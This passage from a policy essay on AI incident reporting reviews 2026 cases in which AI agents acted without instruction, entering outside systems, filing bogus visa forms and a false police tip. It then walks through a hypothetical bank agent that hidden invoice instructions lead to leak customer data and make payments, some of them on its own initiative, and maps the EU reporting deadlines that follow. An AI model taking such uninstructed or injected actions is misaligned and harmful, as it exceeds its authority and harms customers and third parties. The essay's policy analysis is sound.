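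OpenAI disclosed its lapse after Hugging Face went public, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for lapses of its own. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the few AI labs yet to disclose a lapse. Voluntary disclosure seems to work best once one company's disclosure makes the others' silence look suspicious, but nobody can count the incidents that companies haven't looked for.

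The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes a voluntary agreement under which developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. None of these categories clearly covers a model that enters someone else's system without being instructed to, and the institute found the details of how companies use the agreement unclear.

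### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara from September 2026, starts from the fact that several places already had reporting laws when these incidents happened. The public nevertheless learned about them from researchers, companies and a government tester. The brief recommends:

1. extending mandatory reporting to near misses;
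2. covering what models do while a company is training them, testing them or using them internally;
3. having independent investigators examine any incident or near miss that is serious enough;
4. making it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it;
5. specifying what data developers must preserve;
6. testing safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences of what they report, to encourage early and candid reports;
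7. requiring developers to plan repairs, checking that they make them, and sharing the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation would close the clearest gap, since nearly every case in the table began in testing or internal use. It isn't enough on its own, because California's law already covers some internal incidents but does not cover these.

Near-miss reporting would help only if lawmakers also changed what counts as an incident. If the reportable event is a death or a billion-dollar loss, 20 bogus visa applications wouldn't count as a near miss. The federal definition of a control incident is a much better starting point, because it covers uninstructed actions that harm nobody.

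A sensible rule would require an individual report when an agent's uninstructed action reaches somebody outside the company, and let the company summarise events that stayed inside. This should keep authorities from receiving far too many reports. In Anthropic's wider search, a first automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, but the second stage found no incidents as severe as the four the company already knew about. A public office could easily read four reports and a quarterly summary of the minor incidents, though it could not read 9.2 million reports.

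Independent investigation would most directly address self-classification. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, the evaluation organisation, investigate for eight weeks, with a possible extension, broad access to transcripts, and permission for employees to share confidential information. This is much more generous than the six days OpenAI allowed its outside researchers, but it is still voluntary for the company. The Office of Rep. Casar had to ask Anthropic twice whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, because the company's first reply did not address the question. An investigator with legal powers could insist on an answer.

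Investigations can also leak sensitive information. The records of a break-in may show how to repeat it, and may identify victims who would rather stay anonymous. Anthropic published one lightly redacted transcript but withheld others to protect the organisations affected. Investigators should get the full record under a duty of confidentiality, and the findings should be published after the victims have fixed their systems. The authority should decide which incidents are serious enough to investigate, because leaving that decision to the developer would bring back the problem of self-classification.

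Tracing agents would have been of limited help. A label on the web request might have told the Philadelphia police that an AI had written their tip. But the organisations in Anthropic's July report that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed an intruder, so they probably wouldn't have looked for a label. An agent that gets around other controls might also remove its label.

The case for preserving data is stronger. In August Anthropic discovered a fourth intrusion, dating from January, only because it had kept transcripts for seven months. A company that deleted its test records after 30 days would have found nothing and could truthfully have reported no incidents. Long storage poses much less privacy risk for tests with invented companies than for customers' conversations.

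The January intrusion also supports the last recommendation. It came from an exercise by the same outside firm as the break-ins from April onwards, and involved the same kind of mistaken internet connection. Spotting it at the time and warning the other developers might have prevented most of the later break-ins. Companies may worry that sharing such lessons gives away security details or commercial secrets, but a useful warning in this case only had to tell developers to check that their test environments really were offline.

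### Safe harbours and candour

The safe harbour is the hardest recommendation to get right. Without one, a company's lawyers have good reason to delay reporting an incident until they know how bad it looks, but if the protection is too broad, a negligent company could avoid paying the people it harmed by reporting the incident.

A narrow version could protect the report but not the underlying facts. A victim could still obtain the original logs and sue, but couldn't use the company's analysis of its own mistakes as an admission. Regulators could agree not to fine a company for what it reveals within, say, 72 hours of detecting an incident. The protection would lapse if the company reported late or left out something important. OpenAI would then have had a reason to write to Canberra in August, with an incomplete account, instead of waiting until September.

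This would still disadvantage victims somewhat, because a developer's own explanation is often the best evidence of what went wrong. Kara suggests a pilot, which seems right. After a year or two, a government could compare how early and detailed the protected reports were, and drop the scheme if companies had used it mainly to weaken claims.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and found that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability. The two goals often call for opposite designs. A voluntary system meant for learning won't attract many reports if the agency that receives them also issues fines. They therefore suggest that a government with both goals may need separate systems.

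Their framework has seven dimensions. The last column applies them to the incidents of 2026.

| Dimension | Options | What the 2026 cases favour |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | A separate channel for each |
| Who sends and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, other outsiders, governments | Testing firms and victims as well as developers |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | One form for all three, because the label may change |
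| How far the risk went | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Any uninstructed action that reaches an outsider |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory notice of the facts, protected analysis of the causes |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidentiality for the organisations affected |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | A quick warning to other developers, then any audit |

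The White House's demand is clearly about accountability, while the voluntary federal practices are mainly about learning. It would be better to split the contents of a report than to send all of it to everyone, which would be convenient but would show a company's most candid analysis to the officials who might punish the company. The basic facts (what the agent did, when, and to whom) could go to every relevant agency and to the victim, while the analysis of why the incident happened could go only to the technical agency, under the safe harbour.

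### Reports from outsiders

Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from more kinds of people. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. They cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added useful details to another 7% that other sources had already reported.

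Outsiders may matter more in incidents involving AI agents. Researchers found the wiki posts before OpenAI's monitoring did, and a newspaper asked questions before Google made its announcement. Employees of a testing firm might have reported the shared fault months earlier if they had noticed it and had somewhere to report it.

But outsiders can report only what they can see, and the State Department apparently did not know that an AI had filled in its forms. Open channels also attract false reports. The Philadelphia police run the kind of public reporting form that reformers want for AI incidents, and an AI used it to submit a false report. The spam filter caught that report, but a filter strict enough to stop thousands of invented reports will sometimes discard a true one from a person who can't explain the technical details.

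Authorities could reduce this problem by giving known developers, testing firms and researchers a verified channel with somebody on duty, and keeping a slower one for the public. OpenAI emailed Services Australia through the slower kind, which may have been the only one available, and staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email.

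## Incidents that several authorities take up at once

The incidents that nobody had to report mostly happened during AI developers' tests. When an agent fails at a bank, the bank usually has to tell several authorities, because it already answers to regulators for the way it handles other people's money and personal data.

In a hypothetical example, a Belgian bank runs an agent that answers customers' questions and makes transfers for them. The bank bought the software from a vendor and installed it on its own servers. A customer uploads an invoice in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The agent emails a file on 4,000 customers to an outside address. The bank also finds 37 payments that no customer ordered. Its fraud team confirms the leak and the first of the payments at 09:00 on a Monday.

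At 13:00 the bank classifies the incident as major under DORA, the EU's cybersecurity law for financial firms. It tells the vendor at 14:00 and sends its first report to the financial supervisor at 16:00.

### The timetable

| Due | Hours after discovery | Report and recipient | What starts the clock | Main facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 17:00 | 8 | Bank's initial notification to the financial supervisor (DORA) | Classification as major, but never later than 24 hours after awareness | What happened, when the bank detected and classified it, which criteria it met |
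| Tuesday 14:00 | 29 | Vendor's early warning to the national CERT and ENISA (Cyber Resilience Act) | The vendor's awareness | The product and the countries where it is on sale |
| Thursday 09:00 | 72 | Bank's breach notification to the data protection authority (GDPR) | The bank's awareness | People and records affected, likely consequences, remedies |
| Thursday 14:00 | 77 | Vendor's fuller notification to the same bodies | The vendor's awareness | The weakness, how the attacker used it, what users can do |
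| Thursday 16:00 | 79 | Bank's intermediate report to the supervisor | Submission of the initial notification | Customers and payments affected, method of attack, recovery |
| 14 days after a fix is available | – | Vendor's final report | Availability of the fix | Severity, what is known of the attacker, details of the fix |
| A month after the intermediate report | – | Bank's final report to the supervisor | Submission of the intermediate report | Root cause, actual losses |

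The first two DORA deadlines come from the Official Journal of the EU's *Time limits for the initial notification* (2025). Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws* lists most of the reports' contents.

The bank has some control over the first deadline because it decides when to classify the incident. Delaying that decision could gain it at most 16 hours, until 09:00 on Tuesday. It cannot delay the GDPR deadline, which runs from awareness however the bank classifies the event. The intermediate report is due 72 hours after the bank submits the first report, so filing early also brings the next deadline forward.

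The bank must also tell the customers. The GDPR requires this because the leak is likely to create a high risk for them, and DORA requires it because a major incident has affected their financial interests. One letter can satisfy both rules. The bank is unlikely to report to an AI regulator, because an agent that answers questions and makes transfers is probably not high-risk under the AI Act.

### What duplication costs

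The bank and its vendor have to file five reports in just over three days, while the same few people are trying to stop the payments. Keeping the facts consistent across the reports is harder than repeating information, much of which is trivial to enter. The Official Journal of the EU's *Templates for the reporting of major incidents* (2025) begin with the bank's name, its identification code and two contact people, which take a few minutes to type.

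By Monday afternoon the bank has found only 31 of the 37 payments. It finds the other six on Wednesday. If the payments team tells the supervisor about those six but doesn't tell the bank's own privacy team, two authorities will have different figures and may suspect the bank of hiding something. The figures can also differ when both are correct, because DORA reports count clients and GDPR notifications count people. A file on 4,000 customers might also name 600 joint account holders and guarantors. The bank can avoid most of this confusion by keeping one dated record of the facts and filling in every form from it. Each entry should include when the bank learned the fact and the log that supports it.

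The supervisor, the data protection authority, the police, the vendor and at least one insurer may all want the agent's logs. If they all search the live system, they could overwrite the evidence they need. One person should make a sealed copy and give each investigator a duplicate of only the parts they may lawfully see.

Authorities may also give conflicting instructions. The police might want the agent left exactly as it was, while the data protection authority wants it to stop processing customers' data and the supervisor wants safe payments to resume. Isolating the agent and copying its state before shutting it down will usually satisfy all three.

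Providers will need to take more care with high-risk systems once the AI Act's rule against altering evidence applies. Under the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, authorities should consider software updates, configuration changes and disabled monitoring tools when they judge whether a provider has altered a system. An emergency patch could therefore count as an alteration.

Publicity is another source of conflict. Customers need a prompt warning so they can watch their accounts, but the police may not want to alert the attacker, and the vendor's other clients are vulnerable to the same attack until it has a fix. The GDPR's introductory notes allow for the interests of law enforcement when early disclosure could hamper an investigation. The bank can tell customers which data leaked and which payments it is examining without explaining how the hidden instructions worked.

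No general EU rule establishes which order takes priority when two authorities give the bank orders it can't obey together. The bank should send each authority a copy of the other's order and ask them to resolve the conflict. In the meantime, it should take the action it can most easily reverse.

There is little measured evidence of how much overlapping reports burden companies. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* describes parallel channels with similar but not identical timelines and templates. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. Neither shows how large the burden is. The EU's current plan to simplify reporting arrived without an impact assessment, as the government chairing the member states' talks complained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). Claims about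 savings from that plan therefore deserve some scepticism.

### Which rules take priority

DORA takes priority over NIS2, so the bank doesn't have to report the incident again under NIS2. The national CERT can still learn of it, because DORA requires supervisors to pass details to other authorities with a role, including CERTs, and lets countries require financial firms to send their reports directly to the CERT as well. DORA doesn't replace the GDPR, so the bank must still notify the data protection authority.

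The GDPR reduces duplication between countries. If the Belgian bank also has customers in France and Luxembourg, it notifies the Belgian authority, which leads the case. The Belgian authority must share its draft decision with the other two. If either objects and the three can't agree, the European Data Protection Board decides. A group with a separate bank in each country may benefit less, because each bank may be responsible for its own customers' data. A company with no establishment in the EU doesn't benefit and must notify the authority in every country where affected people live.

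Article 73(9) of the AI Act limits what providers of certain high-risk systems must report if they already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. Under the Act, they have to report only infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and not deaths, damaged property or disrupted infrastructure.

Suppose the attack happened in 2028, and the Belgian bank had built the agent itself and also used it to decide who gets a loan, which is a high-risk use. The Commission's draft treats DORA as equivalent, so the bank would have to report under Article 73 only if the leak counted as an infringement of fundamental rights. The draft limits that category to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". It doesn't specify whether 4,000 customers is a large scale. If a software company had built the agent, it would probably have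 no reporting duties under DORA, so the exemption from other Article 73 reports wouldn't apply to it.

Little would be lost in the bank's case, because the AI Act normally makes the financial supervisor the market surveillance authority for a bank's high-risk systems, and that supervisor would already have the DORA report.

The exemption is harder to defend for infrastructure. The draft also treats reporting under NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which covers operators of essential services, as equivalent to reporting to the AI regulator. On this reading, if an electricity company's own AI system wrongly cut the power and a patient on a home ventilator died as a result, the company would report the outage to the cybersecurity and infrastructure authorities but not to the AI regulator. It would have to tell the AI regulator if the system had cut power mainly to poor districts,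 because the draft gives that as an example of discrimination.

Medical devices have a similar exemption under Article 73(10). Makers of machinery, lifts and toys that contain high-risk AI may have to report the same incident under two laws. The draft leaves overlaps with the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act for later guidance.

A market surveillance authority that receives a report about fundamental rights must tell the national bodies that protect those rights. Under NIS2, a cybersecurity authority that finds a likely personal data breach must inform the data protection authority, and it can't fine a company for conduct that the data protection authority has already fined. More generally, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that two authorities may punish the same conduct under different laws if the rules are clear, the authorities coordinate, and the total penalty is proportionate.

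### The proposed single entry point

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would create a single EU reporting point, a portal run by ENISA that would forward each report to the right authorities. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the triggers, contents and deadlines under NIS2 would stay the same. The proposal covers reports under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and the EU's rules on electronic identity, but not serious incident reports under the AI Act. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked for those to be added, along with reports under the Cyber Resilience Act.

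The portal is not yet law, and the member states' negotiating position would replace it with one entry point in each country and an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position.

The information point would do much less than the portal. Under the June draft in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), it would tell companies which rules apply and which national entry point to contact, but it could not accept, forward or store reports. National entry points might not do all of those things either, because the draft lets each country choose their functions.

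Agence Europe's *Trade secrets rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several governments rejected the EU portal because of its complexity and the risks to national security and information security. A database of unfixed weaknesses across Europe would attract spies. CENTR, an association of European domain registries, adds that a company usually answers to the authorities of one country, so an EU portal would mostly help a limited number of non-EU companies. The software industry group BSA takes the opposite view and criticises "fragmented and overlapping national reporting channels".

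CENTR's argument is convincing for the Belgian bank, because a good Belgian portal that sent one report to both the supervisor and the data protection authority would save the bank almost as much work as an EU portal. Denmark already has one national platform for these reports and told the other governments that it had "benefited greatly", according to comments published by the Council of the EU. But a global company with several European subsidiaries would gain more from the Commission's EU portal.

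Neither version would reduce the number of investigations, because each authority would receive the same form but keep its own powers and ask its own questions. The vendor would also still report separately under the Cyber Resilience Act.

The most useful part of the June draft may be a less noticed provision that gives the Commission six months after the law takes effect to compare the definitions, thresholds, deadlines and forms in the five sets of rules. ENISA would then write guidelines for aligning them more closely. Being able to use the same customer count and description of the cause in every report would save the bank more effort than uploading the reports to the same website. The draft leaves the AI Act out of this comparison, and it should be included.

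### Why a second authority can help

Overlap is useful because one authority can catch what another misses. The bank's supervisor may concentrate on restoring payments and never ask why an agent that answers customers one at a time could export 4,000 records, but the data protection authority almost certainly will. The CERT might discover that a bank in another country received the same invoice.

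After the Hugging Face breach, California required no report, but the European AI Office sent OpenAI formal requests for information. If the two had agreed in advance that California alone would handle such incidents, the public inquiry might have ended there.

Reporting to a second authority also limits the damage when a firm classifies an incident to suit itself. If the bank wrongly decides that the incident isn't major, the supervisor may hear nothing, but the bank must still notify the data protection authority under the GDPR, and that authority can alert the supervisor.

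That safeguard works only if authorities share what they know. *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the EU's Court of Auditors has criticised the EU's response to major cyber incidents and warned that gaps in information sharing hinder it. Three authorities that each have a third of the facts may do worse than one authority that has them all, and each may assume that another is leading. Each additional copy of the logs can also leak. These problems are hardest on small companies, where the person filling in the forms may be the only one who knows how to repair the agent.

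The best arrangement keeps several authorities involved, asks the company for each fact only once, and names one authority to coordinate requests for evidence. Article 73(9) is wrong to spare the company an extra report by leaving the AI regulator uninformed, because the authority that receives the first report could forward a copy.

### Changing the label

Nine days after the discovery, the bank's investigators finish putting the agent's log in order. They find that the six payments discovered late took place on the Sunday, 11 hours before the customer uploaded the invoice. The agent had read about unpaid bills in customers' messages and paid them, but the customers had only asked when the bills were due. The log shows no hostile text and no fault in the payment tool.

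The attack therefore explains the leak and 31 of the 37 payments. The other six were uninstructed actions, so a filter that blocks hidden instructions would not have stopped them. Requiring customers to approve every payment would have stopped all 37.

A company should reconsider its label when it finds evidence of one of these kinds:

- **Cause:** a harmful action happened before its supposed cause, or still happens in a rerun without it.
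- **Consequences:** new victims, losses or affected countries take the incident over a legal threshold.
- **Role:** the company learns that somebody used the agent for a high-risk purpose, or that a different company counts as its provider.

When the evidence changes, the company can correct its reports in five steps. Pressure from an insurer or a bad headline does not count as evidence.

1. Record the new fact, the log that supports it and the time at which the company learned it. That time may start a new reporting deadline.
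2. Check every set of rules again for each harmful action, including rules that the company had ruled out.
3. Tell everyone who received the old label, and any authority whose trigger the new facts meet. The vendor, the model's developer and the insurers need to know as well.
4. Send a dated correction that lists which statements have changed, which still stand and why. Keep the earlier version.
5. Continue to meet the original deadlines until the authority confirms that they no longer apply.

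The bank should send its supervisor an updated intermediate report immediately, since the final report isn't due for several more weeks. The vendor should correct its report under the Cyber Resilience Act if it attributed all 37 payments to the attacker. The main facts in the GDPR notification don't change, because the attack still explains the leak, but the bank should correct anything it said there about the payments.

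DORA's forms make corrections fairly easy. The underlying regulation lets a bank update earlier information in its later reports (EUR-Lex), and the *Data glossary and instructions for the reporting of major incidents* (Official Journal of the EU, 2025) includes an option for "major incident reclassified as non-major". A bank can use that option only if the incident never met the criteria for a major one, so a quick repair or an innocent explanation isn't enough (Official Journal of the EU, 2025).

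Under the GDPR, a company that has reported a suspected breach can later tell the authority that no breach occurred, and the European Data Protection Board's guidelines confirm that there is no penalty for having reported it. Authorities should still ask for evidence when a company downgrades an incident, because a company usually gains more from removing a serious label than from adding one.
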